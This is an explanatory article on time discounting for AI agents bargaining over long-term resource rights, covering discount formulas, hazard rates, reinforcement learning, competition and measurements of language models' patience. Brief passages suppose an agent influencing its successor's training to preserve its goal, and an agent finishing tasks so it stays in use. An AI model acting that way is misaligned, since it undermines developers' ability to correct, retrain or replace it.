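# Time discounting in AI agents and long-term agreements with humans

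## What it means to discount the future

Time discounting means giving less weight to a good or bad outcome because it is further in the future. Economists use it to compare things that happen at different dates, such as the price of a flood wall this year and the floods it will prevent in sixty years. Game theorists use it to work out when two parties will keep honoring an agreement that no third party enforces, and computer scientists build it into programs that learn from reward. Researchers in all three fields use the same formula but don't always mean the same thing by it, which matters when asking how patient an artificial agent would be.

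Suppose a town and an AI agent (a software system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) agree on who may use a stretch of desert suited to solar power. The town gets the land for the next hundred years, and the agent gets it from then on. Each side then holds a resource right, which is a recognised claim to use or own land, energy, minerals, computing power or a region of space, for a stated time or for ever. This example sets aside for now whether an AI could hold such a right and who would enforce it. How good a bargain this is depends heavily on how much weight the agent and the town each give today to energy a hundred years away.

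### The basic quantities

The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. With yearly periods and a δ of 0.95, the agent values a megawatt-hour next year as much as 0.95 megawatt-hours today. The *discount rate*, r, is the equivalent percentage per period, defined by δ = 1/(1 + r), so a higher rate means a lower factor. An agent with a high factor is called patient and one with a low factor impatient, without implying praise or blame.

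Under *exponential discounting*, the agent applies the same factor, δ, in every period, so a benefit t periods away has weight δ^t. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply this to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They read the formula to mean that an agent is indifferent between a guaranteed $9 in t periods and $9 × δ^t now. The immediate amount is the *present value* of the later sum. To value a stream of benefits, the agent discounts each one according to when it arrives and adds up the results.

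An exponential discounter is also *time-consistent*, meaning that when the time to choose comes, it still prefers the option it preferred earlier. For example, an agent choosing between X one period from now and Y two periods from now prefers X today if δX > δ²Y. One period later it prefers X if X > δY, which is the same condition divided by δ. Most other ways of discounting lack this property, including hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones.

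Small differences in the yearly rate compound into enormous ones over a century.

| Discount rate per year | Discount factor δ | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 30 years | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | 21 years | 61% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 3.5% | 0.966 | 30 years | 71% | 36% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.990 | 101 years | 91% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1,001 years | 99% | 97% | 90% |

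The *effective horizon* is 1/(1−δ), the sum of the infinite series of weights 1 + δ + δ² + …. An agent that discounts at 5% a year therefore values one unit of energy every year, starting now and continuing forever, as much as 21 units now. An agent that discounts at 0.1% values it as much as 1,001 units now. Benefits that arrive after the horizon still count, and a benefit that arrives at the horizon has a little over a third of its full weight.

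At 5% a year, then, energy from the desert a hundred years away keeps under 1% of its weight, and at 0.1% it keeps about 90%. If the town discounts at the higher rate and the agent at the lower, the town parts with almost nothing by its own lights, and the agent receives something that counts at nearly full weight. (Nothing so far guarantees that the difference runs in that direction.)

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the exponential model in 1937. According to Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, he wanted to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from extra income, not to develop a theory of patience. He thought that the way someone spreads spending over time might reveal this, but he needed a rule for weighing later satisfaction against earlier, so he assumed a constant discount rate. He called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that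 people behave this way, and he disavowed any link between his formula and welfare. Economists still adopted the model almost at once. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, and point out that no experiment had shown it to be true. The constant rate is a convenient assumption that rationality doesn't require of people, and Miller and Yampolskiy warn against assuming that a rational machine would have one either.

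### Impatience and its look-alikes

A single discount rate can combine several different reasons for preferring the near future. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for wanting satisfaction sooner rather than later. *Pure time preference* is the strict case of caring less about an outcome only because it is later, apart from any effect of risk, growth or interest.

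In his 1928 paper on saving, which underlies much of this work, the mathematician Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Beard and Kaczmarek disagree in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. A parent who puts their own child first doesn't claim that the child's wellbeing is worth more than a stranger's. Likewise, they argue, people alive now can have stronger duties to nearer generations without valuing anyone's welfare differently because of when they live. Whether pure time preference is justified is a separate question from how much of it people have, and one government's published calculations suggest that it may be a small part of the total discount rate.

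HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, tells officials to discount the costs and benefits of public projects at 3.5% a year for the first thirty years. Its guidance *Discounting* (February 2026) divides this rate into 0.5% for pure time preference (impatience in the strict sense), 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% because people in the future will probably be richer.

People can discount the future without being impatient, because they may not be there to collect a later reward. John Rae, who began the economic study of the subject in 1834, observed that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", and that the same people live more frugally once they move somewhere healthy. Perhaps only their circumstances had changed. Nicholas Stern used the 0.1% rate in the table in his review of the economics of climate change, and Beard and Kaczmarek note that it consisted entirely of an assumed yearly risk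 of human extinction.

An agent may also prefer to have resources early because it can invest them. If it can lend at 5%, it will want at least $105 next year in place of $100 now, however patient it is, because it could turn the $100 into $105 itself. Miller and Yampolskiy show that any agent able to borrow and lend freely at one interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. Its choices about money therefore depend on the interest rate and don't reveal its time preference. In the desert example, an agent with no pure time preference might still press hard for the first century, since it could use the early energy to build more panels and have more of everything later, so a wish for early access is only weak evidence of impatience.

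**Diminishing value as one grows richer.** An extra unit usually does less good for someone who already has a lot. Economists combine this effect with impatience in the *Ramsey rule* for the discount rate, r = ρ + ηg. Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference (which many economists write as δ), g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls as consumption rises. With η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the good that one more unit does. At 2% growth, people consume about seven times as much after a century, so a unit given to them then does about 14% of the good it would do now, before accounting for impatience. HM Treasury uses these values of η and g, but leaves out the ηg term for health because, it argues, an extra year of life doesn't lose value as incomes rise. Similarly, an AI agent whose goal counts every unit of energy equally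 would have an η of zero, so growth would give it no reason to discount.

An agent with a fixed end date gives rewards a weight of 1 up to that date and 0 after it. A tenant with five years left on a lease, for example, won't pay for a roof that lasts forty, but this isn't a sign of impatience. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), a study of how learning programs should weigh later rewards, calls this a fixed lifetime and shows that it is time-consistent. A window that moves with the agent, always covering the same number of steps ahead, can make the agent postpone a reward forever. In the paper's example, a reward grows with each step the agent waits, from one half to two thirds to three quarters and higher. An agent that looks only at the present step and the next always sees a bigger reward one step away, so it keeps waiting and gets nothing. An exponential discounter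 with a factor of 0.9 takes the three quarters at the third step.

### Survival and the effective discount factor

Risk needs closer treatment, because it enters the arithmetic in exactly the same place as impatience. Call h the *hazard rate*: the chance per period that the agent, the other party or the agreement ceases to exist. The chance that all of them last one period is 1−h, and if the hazard stays constant the chance that they last t periods is (1−h)^t. A benefit due at that date has weight δ^t if it arrives, so its expected weight now is

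δ^t × (1−h)^t = [δ(1−h)]^t.

The bracket contains the *effective discount factor*, which is the discount factor multiplied by the chance that the relationship survives the period. It behaves exactly like an ordinary discount factor.

Suppose the desert agreement has a 2% chance each year of ending because of war, bankruptcy, a change of law or the agent's replacement by a newer model. An agent that discounts at 0.1% then has an effective discount factor of about 0.979. Its effective horizon drops from 1,001 years to 48, and the weight it gives to energy a century away falls from 90% to 12%. For a town that discounts at 5%, the horizon drops only from 21 years to 15. The shared hazard shortens the more patient party's horizon far more, so the two horizons end up much closer together than they would be based on discount rates alone.

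An agent's choices may not reveal how impatient it is, because a risk of not surviving can have the same effect as impatience. An agent with no impatience and a 5% hazard has an effective discount factor of 0.95, and so does an agent with no hazard and a δ of 0.95. The two will always make the same choices, so watching them for longer doesn't help to tell them apart. The same problem arises with uncertainty about things other than survival. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) write the present value of a project's effects in year t as the expected net benefits divided by (1 + r)^t. They observe that any change to the rate r has an equivalent change to the expected benefits. A low bid for a right in the distant future may therefore come from an agent that gives distant things little weight, or from one that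 gives them full weight but expects to receive little. Even the people who set a rate can lose track of what it includes. According to Freeman and Groom, the Treasury's 1% for catastrophe combines existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence in unspecified amounts.

Experiments on people have the same problem. In one that Frederick and colleagues describe, respondents imagined arriving to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" institute that was "temporarily short of funds", and then named the later sum that would make up for the wait. Their answers implied yearly discount rates of between 9% and 60%. But the respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, could have earned interest on the money, and had an obvious reason to doubt that an institute short of funds would pay. Without these influences, Frederick and colleagues say, there might be no pure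 time preference left.

They also report a Dutch experiment that deliberately varied the risk. When one group was offered 100 florins at once or 110 in a month, 82% took the money at once. When a second group chose between a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second, only 39% preferred the earlier option. Much of the appeal of immediate money seems to have been its certainty. The result doesn't fit the formula above, though, because halving both chances should leave the comparison unchanged. People apparently place extra value on certainty. Whether an artificial agent would do the same is an open question that the formula can't settle.

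An agent may discount a future reward because the reward might never arrive (hazard) or because it prefers to have things sooner (pure time preference). The practical test for separating the two is to vary the hazard while holding the delay fixed. If a credible guarantee makes the agent more willing to wait, hazard explains some of the discount. If the guarantee changes nothing, the agent may be impatient, or it may not believe the guarantee. The distinction matters for any long agreement because the parties can address a hazard with insurance, backups or a sturdier contract, but these measures don't change pure time preference.

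### The discount factor in reinforcement learning

Some artificial agents have an explicit discount factor. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts in a series of steps, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The usual target is the sum of all later rewards, each weighted by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 and t counts steps. This is the exponential formula with a different letter, but there are two problems with reading γ as the machine's patience.

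The discount factor γ applies per step, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts, so converting γ to a yearly rate requires knowing the step length. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and a century for a planner that acts once a year. With one step a day, 0.99 compounds to a yearly factor of about 0.026, or a discount rate of roughly 3,800% a year. To match someone who discounts at 5% a year, the same daily agent would need a γ of about 0.99987.

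The other problem is that γ may be there for mathematical convenience. Suppose a program that could run forever must choose between a plan that yields 1 unit of reward per step and a plan that yields 2. Without discounting, both plans add up to infinity, so their totals give no reason to prefer the better one. With a γ below 1, the totals are 1/(1−γ) and 2/(1−γ), and the second plan is worth more. Lattimore and Hutter list this convenience among the justifications for exponential discounting, along with time-consistency and the modelling of a fixed interest rate. They add a philosophical justification, that the agent dies with probability 1−γ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. On that reading, γ reflects a hazard rate and the agent has no pure time preference. They also discuss dropping γ and letting the environment supply any reason to prefer early rewards, provided that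 the total stays finite. γ is also part of the training objective, and how patiently the finished system chooses between earlier and later rewards has to be measured separately.

### Caring about the future and planning for it

An agent can give the far future full weight and still be very bad at providing for it. Early economists conflated caring less about the future with failing to foresee it. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, and Arthur Pigou wrote that "our telescopic faculty is defective". Both were describing poor foresight, which makes people act as if they cared less about the future.

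A program can act as if it discounts the future even when its goal involves no discounting. A chess program's goal is to win, and a win at move 60 counts as much as a win at move 20. But many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead and choose the best line they find. A program that searches ten moves deep acts as if move eleven had no weight, so Lattimore and Hutter class such programs with agents that discount everything beyond a moving window. A faster computer would let the program search further ahead without changing its goal.

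A system might also forecast the desert's yield a century ahead better than any person could, yet give that yield no weight in its choices. So how well an agent plans for the long term is not evidence of how patient it is. Better forecasts help distinguish impatience from poor prediction, because an accurate forecast for year 100 can change the choices of an agent that cares about year 100 but couldn't predict it, and won't change those of an agent that gives year 100 no weight.

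## Whether artificial agents would be more patient than people

The four main arguments that artificial agents would be more patient than people are that they could live much longer, forecast better, reason their way out of impatience, and drive less patient rivals out of business. A longer life would mean a lower hazard rate, and better forecasts would remove errors that look like impatience. Only reflection and competition would affect pure time preference. An agent could easily have one of these advantages without the others.

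### A longer life

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a system far more capable than the best humans, which wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. In his models such a system takes less from people if it is patient enough, so its patience matters a great deal. He thinks it would probably be patient, for these reasons:

1. People die, but a digital system has no natural lifespan, because someone can restore it from a backup.
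2. The vast majority of its existence therefore lies in the future.
3. An agent with so much of its existence ahead gives later outcomes much more weight than a person would.

Thompson offers no evidence for the third step, and the conclusion depends on it.

The first step is true of software, but an agent with no natural lifespan can still be shut down or destroyed. A backup protects it against a failed disk, but not against a government that bans it or an owner who stops paying for the computers. If the risk of such an end is a constant 2% a year, an agent can expect to last 50 years, about the remaining life expectancy of a thirty-year-old in a rich country.

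The third step fails because a long-lived agent may still care little about the future. The effective discount factor is δ(1−h), so it can't exceed δ, however small the hazard h gets. Someone who discounts at 5% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying has an effective horizon of 17.5 years, and immortality would raise it only to 21. In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson likewise doubts that longer human lives would produce longer views, since "even immortals can prioritize the short run".

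Biology doesn't clearly support the third step either. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculated how patient people would be if natural selection had set their preferences. In his model a twenty-year-old woman discounts a five-year delay at 5.9% a year, which is faster than older adults do, although she has more of her life ahead of her. (Other economists have found faults in the model, but it does show that more remaining life and more patience can come apart.)

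Patience doesn't require a long life, either. Thompson's example of a misaligned system is one that wants to maximise the output of paperclips. If its goal counts every paperclip equally, including those that other machines make after it is deleted, it values its own survival only as a means to more paperclips, and it has a reason to plan for paperclip production centuries after its deletion.

### Replacement and successors

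AI companies often replace their models within months or a few years. An agent that cares only about rewards it collects itself would discount future rewards for the risk of being replaced first, so it could be impatient even with almost no pure time preference. Suppose it discounts at only 0.1% a year but has a 40% chance each year of being switched off for good. Its effective annual discount factor is then about 0.6, and its horizon is two and a half years. It would give a benefit ten years away 0.6% of its full weight, while a town that discounts at 5% a year would give it 61%.

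The calculation changes if the agent cares about a goal that its successors may share, because it then depends on the chance that each successor adopts the goal. In *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), a mailing list message, Hanson applied this reasoning to ideas that spread from person to person. A gene has a 50% chance of surviving in each child. He argued that if an idea has only a 10% chance of surviving in the next host, selection on ideas will favor even more impatience than selection on genes does.

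The table applies this to an agent that its developer replaces once a year and that has no other reason to discount. It assumes that if one successor fails to adopt a goal, no later successor will adopt it.

| Chance that each successor shares the goal | Equivalent discount rate per year | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 11% | 35% | 0.003% |
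| 99% | 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

If the agent is replaced every year, even a 90% chance of passing on its goal makes it less patient than the town. An exact copy would almost certainly share the goal, but a new model that the developer trains from scratch might not. The agent would also have a reason to influence its successor's training, because a better chance of passing on the goal is worth as much to it as running longer before it is replaced.

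### Better foresight

Some apparent impatience may be poor forecasting. In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson describe agents that are perfectly patient but can only estimate what a later reward will be worth. Each agent runs a noisy mental simulation of the reward and combines the result with what it already believed about similar rewards.

The discount function follows from ordinary Bayesian averaging. Say that the agent's prior belief has mean m and variance s², and that the variance of the simulation noise grows in proportion to the delay, so that it equals nt after t years. With normal distributions, the agent's best estimate is

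m + D(t) × (simulated value − m), where D(t) = s²/(s² + nt) = 1/(1 + at) and a = n/s².

If *m* is zero, the agent on average values a reward at *D(t)* times its true worth. This is the hyperbolic discount function, even though the agent has no preference for the present. If *a* is 0.1 per year, a reward ten years away gets 50% of its full weight and one a century away gets 9%. For an agent with a tenth of the noise, *a* is 0.01 and the weights are 91% and 50%. In the model, people discount less if they are skilled forecasters, have relevant experience or are encouraged by others to think for longer, and they discount more if they are distracted.

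If noise in people's forecasts explains most of their discounting, an AI that forecasts much better would discount much less. But Gabaix and Laibson assume that agents are perfectly patient, so their model shows that noise could produce discounting without showing how much of people's actual discounting comes from it. Better forecasts wouldn't remove discounting that has other causes.

It is also unclear how much intelligence improves forecasts over a century. Hanson attributes part of the poor quality of long-term plans to weak accountability, because someone who writes a fifty-year plan can retire before it goes wrong, whereas a bad five-year plan can ruin a career. Developers face a similar problem with software, since they can't train a program on the outcomes of hundred-year forecasts it has only just made. An AI's advantage is probably larger in predicting how solar panels will age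 than in predicting who will govern the desert in 2126.

More accurate forecasts don't always make an agent value the future more. When a forecast is noisy, the agent moves its estimate towards the prior mean, which need not be zero. Suppose a typical desert site yields 50 units and the agent's simulation gives 20 for this one. At a delay where D(t) is one half, the agent averages the two and values the site at 35. A perfect forecaster that saw the same 20 would value it at 20, and so would offer less for the right to use it at that date. Better foresight may also reveal that an agreement is likely to collapse, in which case the agent should give the later years less weight.

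### Reflection

Perhaps a sufficiently thoughtful agent would notice that it has no reason to prefer the present and stop preferring it. This argument holds only if distance in time alone is no reason to care less about an outcome, and if reflection makes agents give up preferences they can't justify.

The first premise is attractive because few people would endorse the results of compounding a pure time preference over centuries. At a rate of 5% a year, one person's suffering today matters as much as the same suffering for about 130 people a century from now. By the same rule, someone alive two hundred years ago could have counted a neighbour's toothache as worse than 17,000 of ours.

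Still, careful people have reflected on this and disagreed. Economists still quote Frank Ramsey's condemnation of pure time preference, but even he may not have fully believed it. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that he was repeating the orthodoxy of his day to give his mathematics a coherent moral framework. Elsewhere he wrote, "My picture of the world is drawn in perspective", and said he applied this perspective to time as well as space. He thought the eventual cooling of the world, discounted at compound interest, had almost no present value.

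Beard and Kaczmarek also give reasons for caring less about later wellbeing. One is equality, since people in the future will probably be better off and it may be unfair to ask poorer people now to make sacrifices for them. Derek Parfit objected that some people in the future will be badly off, and that we shouldn't discount their welfare just because others alive then will be rich. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those rich contemporaries should help them. Another reason, which they take from Andreas Mogensen, is that kinship is one source of stronger duties to nearer generations, since concern may fade along the family tree. Neither reason applies easily to a machine. An agent whose goal is to get as much energy as possible has no interest in equality, and an agent whose successors are exact copies has no family tree along which its concern could fade.

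The second premise is weaker. Suppose an agent discounts at 5% a year and considers changing itself into one that discounts at 0.1%. The changed agent would give up 100 units now for 110 in ten years. The original agent values those 110 units at only about 68 today, so it has a reason to refuse the change, even if it is fully informed and reasons without error. Ramsey objected that discounting is *ethically* indefensible, but that will move only an agent that cares whether its preferences are defensible. An AI that developers have trained to reason about ethics much as people do might care. For other agents, reflection is likely to preserve whatever rate they started with, including a rate of zero.

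### Competition

Competition could favour patient agents even if nobody set out to build them. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth, can invest it at 5% a year, and have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Each agent does best by spending a fraction 1−δ of its wealth each year, where δ is its annual discount factor, and investing the rest, so its wealth grows by a factor of 1.05δ. If one agent discounts at 5% a year, this factor is 1 and its wealth never grows. If the other discounts at 0.1%, after a century it has about 119 times its original wealth and owns over 99% of their combined wealth, even though neither agent's preferences have changed.

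In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) used results of this kind to predict what our descendants will want. He reported a model by Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which asexual reproduction selects for investors with logarithmic utility, accurate beliefs and as little time discounting as possible. Sexual reproduction selects on average for discounting by a factor of two per generation. He argued that as people find more ways to pass on information without sex, selection should favor the longer horizon, which suggests a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". He thought the same analysis applied to creatures that clone themselves or design their offspring, so it would cover software that copies itself.

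In Rogers's model, a mother gives something up so that her daughter will have more when she reaches the same age. Because the daughter shares half her mother's genes, selection favors a gene for this kind of saving only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother loses. Doubling over a generation of 28.9 years is a return of about 2.4% a year, close to historical interest rates. The factor of two does not apply when the investor collects the benefit herself, and presumably would not apply when a program saves for an exact copy of itself.

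Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's paper, accept his general approach but find "serious problems" with the model. A 20-year-old mother might save something for her newborn daughter to receive at 20, and a 30-year-old mother something for hers to receive at 30. Each of these transfers needs a different interest rate to break even, so at any single rate most of them won't happen. Rogers also treats all offspring as identical when he measures their value, although some inherit more than others. His 2% therefore doesn't follow. Dilution still occurs in Robson and Szentes's own example, where parents can't tell which of their two children carries the gene for saving and have to give to both. So there is still some reason to expect selection to make exact copies more patient than parents, but no reliable figure for the difference.

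Hanson's prediction may fail for AI agents while their numbers are growing fast. Rogers's full discount rate is (ln 2)/T + p for a benefit that goes to a child and p for one that goes to the investor, where T is the length of a generation and p is the population's growth rate. The post *Natural selection and saving* describes a related model by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, in which the discount rate also follows long-run population growth and lies between zero and a few per cent a year. Rogers could set p to zero because human numbers grew very slowly until the last few centuries, but software can multiply quickly. If the number of AI agents doubled every year, a copy made next year would be half as large a share of the population as one made now, and selection would favour agents that discounted copies by half for each year of delay. These agents would push hard to get land and energy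 early, and selection would favour patience only once they ran out of room to expand.

Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, lists three conditions for evolutionary adaptation: entities must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and those characteristics must affect how well they survive and reproduce. AI models may well differ in patience, and copies of a model would inherit it, but it is doubtful that patience would help a model survive and reproduce. Current AI systems generally don't own capital they can reinvest. Developers run more copies of a model because customers want to use it, and customers may not care how much weight it gives to the distant future. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson argues that if a government controls who may reproduce, selection will favour whatever wins its approval, and that this applies to biological and artificial descendants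 alike. Developers have similar control over which of their models are copied.

Even among agents that own capital, the result depends on the market. *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, an abstract that Hanson circulated, says that discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives in efficient allocations when markets are *complete*, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. This may fail in incomplete markets. Markets for long-term resource rights are incomplete, since nobody sells insurance against, for example, the confiscation of a desert in 2150.

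Selection through competition is also slow. Hanson thinks that it will eventually produce dominant actors that take a long view, but he points out that almost all evolved behaviour so far concerns the short term. Farmers learned to plan a year ahead only after a great deal of cultural selection, and modern organisations plan only a few years ahead. If selection for patience takes many more generations, we can infer little from it about how patient the first AI agents to make agreements with people will be.

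### What training might pass on

Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, which includes a lot of evidence of human impatience. A model that learns its goals from this writing may learn to discount as people do. But the writing also includes work by philosophers who condemn discounting, so the overall effect isn't obvious, and it makes sense to measure the choices that models make.

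Choosing a γ close to 1 doesn't determine how patient an agent will be, because different goals can earn the same reward in training. Thompson describes this as the *inner alignment* problem, in which an AI may learn subgoals that work well in training but lead it away from its designer's intentions after deployment. For example, an agent trained on tasks lasting a few hundred steps might care only about finishing the present task, or it might care about the next thousand years and finish tasks because this keeps it in use. Its behaviour in training could be identical in either case, since none of the tasks involves a choice about anything thirty years away.

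The mismatch can also make an agent less far-sighted than its training objective. Hanson observes that machine-learning systems selected for how a game ends still mostly succeed by reacting to their immediate situation. Developers who try to build agents with short horizons face the opposite problem, because an agent rewarded only for quick results may still want later ones.

### Subjective and calendar time

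An agent with a low discount rate may still be less patient than people if the rate applies to its own thinking time instead of calendar time. Suppose an agent thinks 100 times faster than a person and discounts at 1% per subjective year, meaning a year's worth of its own thinking. It goes through 100 subjective years in one calendar year, so it gives a benefit one calendar year away a weight of 1/1.01^100, or about 37%. That is equivalent to a discount rate of 170% per calendar year. After ten calendar years the weight is 0.005%. To be as patient as a town that discounts at 5% per calendar year, the agent would need a rate of about 0.05% per subjective year.

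Slowing an agent down has the opposite effect. For an agent running at a hundredth of human speed, a century lasts one subjective year, and a benefit at the end of it keeps 99% of its weight. Hanson suggests that an organisation could let slower emulated human minds, which he calls ems, control its long-term choices, because they would naturally take longer views.

Not every reason to discount runs on the agent's own clock. Wars and changes of law arrive at so many per calendar year, however fast anyone thinks. If an agent runs at s times human speed, discounts at ρ per subjective year and faces a hazard h per calendar year, the weight it gives to a benefit one calendar year away is

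(1−h)/(1+ρ)^s.

With a hazard of 2% per calendar year and a ρ of 1% per subjective year, the agent's discount factor for one calendar year is 0.97 at human speed and 0.36 at 100 times human speed. At the higher speed, nearly all the discounting comes from the agent's own impatience, so removing the hazard would hardly change its choices.

An agent that discounts only in subjective time could avoid experiencing the wait by having itself switched off until the benefit is due. The agreement could still fail in the meantime, and at a 2% annual risk of failure, its chance of lasting a century is about 13%. But even a very fast and impatient agent might accept a right that begins in a hundred years if it trusted the arrangement. An agent whose goal concerns the outside world, such as the number of paperclips in each calendar year, has no obvious reason to discount by subjective time.

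### Agents that do not discount at all

An agent with no pure time preference and no hazard is the extreme case of patience. It can't rank its plans by total reward when those totals are infinite. The natural substitute is the average reward per step over the long run, which Hutter (2006) compares with discounting in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*.

A long-run average does not weight rewards by when they arrive. An agent that maximised it would be indifferent to giving up the desert for the first thousand years, or the first million, because no finite period affects an average over infinite time. The average may also not exist. In one of Hutter's examples, the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, so the average swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

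An agent that doesn't discount may also never collect a reward. Hutter's example uses a growing reward, similar to the one that an agent with a moving window never collects. The agent can collect it only once, and gets (k−1)/k if it acts at step k. If it knows that step 100 is its last, it acts then and gets 0.99. If there is no last step, it waits forever, even though it looks at the whole future, because waiting another step always increases the reward.

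Beard and Kaczmarek describe a miser with the same problem. The miser doesn't care when they consume, and their savings keep growing, so they always do better by investing for longer and live in poverty while becoming very rich. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called bliss. At each moment, the amount saved multiplied by the value of one more unit of spending should equal the gap between bliss and present enjoyment. As people approach the ceiling, they save a smaller share of their income, and eventually they have no need to save. This solution doesn't work for an agent whose goal counts every unit of energy equally, because that goal has no ceiling.

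A small hazard can prevent endless waiting, but only if it persists. If Hutter's waiting agent has a 0.1% chance of ceasing to exist at each step, its best choice is to act at step 32, for a reward of about 0.97. No real agent is completely safe, but the hazard may shrink over time. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every year as the agent becomes more secure, the agent has about a 98% chance of surviving forever, and the totals are infinite again.

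Hutter also discusses discounting that becomes gentler as the agent ages. A fixed γ permanently limits how far ahead an agent looks (10 to 20 steps for a γ of 0.95), and for any such limit there is some task that needs a longer view. He considers giving step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) instead. The weights of all steps from k onwards then add up to 1/k, and half of that total always falls within the next k steps, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Its preferences stay consistent because the weight of each date doesn't depend on when the agent considers it. If one step is a year, such an agent places about 5% of its remaining weight on what happens more than a century later when it is in its fifth year, and 83% when it is in its five-hundredth. It would therefore bargain very differently over a long-term agreement at those two ages.

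## How language models choose between sooner and later rewards

The arguments so far concern hypothetical agents, but researchers have begun to measure the patience of existing language models with a test that economists and psychologists use on people. The results conflict. The same model can look several times more patient than a person or slightly less patient, depending on how the researcher asks, and some models make choices that don't fit any discount rate.

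### From choices to a curve

The tester asks the subject to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as $1,000 now or $1,500 in a year. The tester then varies the later amount to find the *indifference point*, where the subject's choice flips. If the choice flips at $1,250, a dollar in a year has a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. The tester repeats this for other delays and fits a formula to the resulting weights.

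Exponential discounting weights a reward after a delay t by δ^t. Hyperbolic discounting usually weights it by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With a k of 0.25 per year and a δ of 0.8, both formulas give a weight of 0.8 after one year. After ten years, the hyperbolic weight is 0.29 and the exponential weight is 0.11.

The test works only if the subject's choices are orderly, meaning that a larger later reward never makes the subject less willing to wait and a longer delay never makes it more willing. Software will fit a curve to disorderly choices too, but the fitted k then does not measure patience.

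### What GPT-4o's hyperbola implies

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued the same as $1,000 now, then tested whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve fitted these estimates better. For GPT-4o, the hyperbolic curve fitted closely and the exponential curve fitted badly. Across the models they compared, the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, while the exponential fit got worse. They left models that gave no consistent curve out of the main analysis.

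Mazeika and colleagues infer from this that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", but a hyperbolic shape can't show that without the value of k. On a hyperbolic curve, $1,000 in five years is worth about $16 now if k is 1 per month, and $625 if k is 0.01 per month. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, as the researchers point out, and people are usually considered impatient.

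There is something to the inference if we hold the five-year weight fixed. Suppose a model gives half weight to money five years away. An exponential through that point gives money a century away a weight of 0.0001%, while a hyperbola gives it 4.8%, about 50,000 times as much. So the choice of formula matters enormously for a hundred-year agreement. But the longest delay in the experiment was five years, and nothing in the data shows that the same curve continues for another ninety-five. (A hyperbola needn't reflect a preference about time either, since Gabaix and Laibson's perfectly patient agents produce one when their forecasts are noisy.)

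### One model, two estimates of patience

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) estimated k in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They used the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum days or months later. They gave it to Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B, and to versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They also ran a *boundary search* on the same 27 items with the two Qwen models, moving the later amount up or down until the model's answer flipped, up to a limit of twenty times the immediate sum.

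The table gives some of their estimates of k and the weights calculated from them using the hyperbolic formula. The figure for people comes from an earlier study of the questionnaire.

| Subject and method | k per day | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | 17% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | 52% | 10% | 1.1% |
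| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, questionnaire | 0.0016 | 63% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, boundary search (median) | 0.018 | 13% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| For comparison: the town, at 5% a year | – | 95% | 61% | 0.8% |

On the questionnaire, the models look five to eight times more patient than people. They still look much less patient than a town that discounts at 5% a year, and would continue to look less patient for most of a century if their discount curves extended that far. Being more patient than people on this test therefore doesn't require much patience, because people answering questions about small sums and short delays discount far more steeply than any finance ministry.

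The boundary search reverses even that comparison for Qwen3-4B, giving it a median k about seven times its questionnaire value and slightly above the figure for people. Qwen3-8B was harder to measure because its answer flipped on only 8 of the 27 items.

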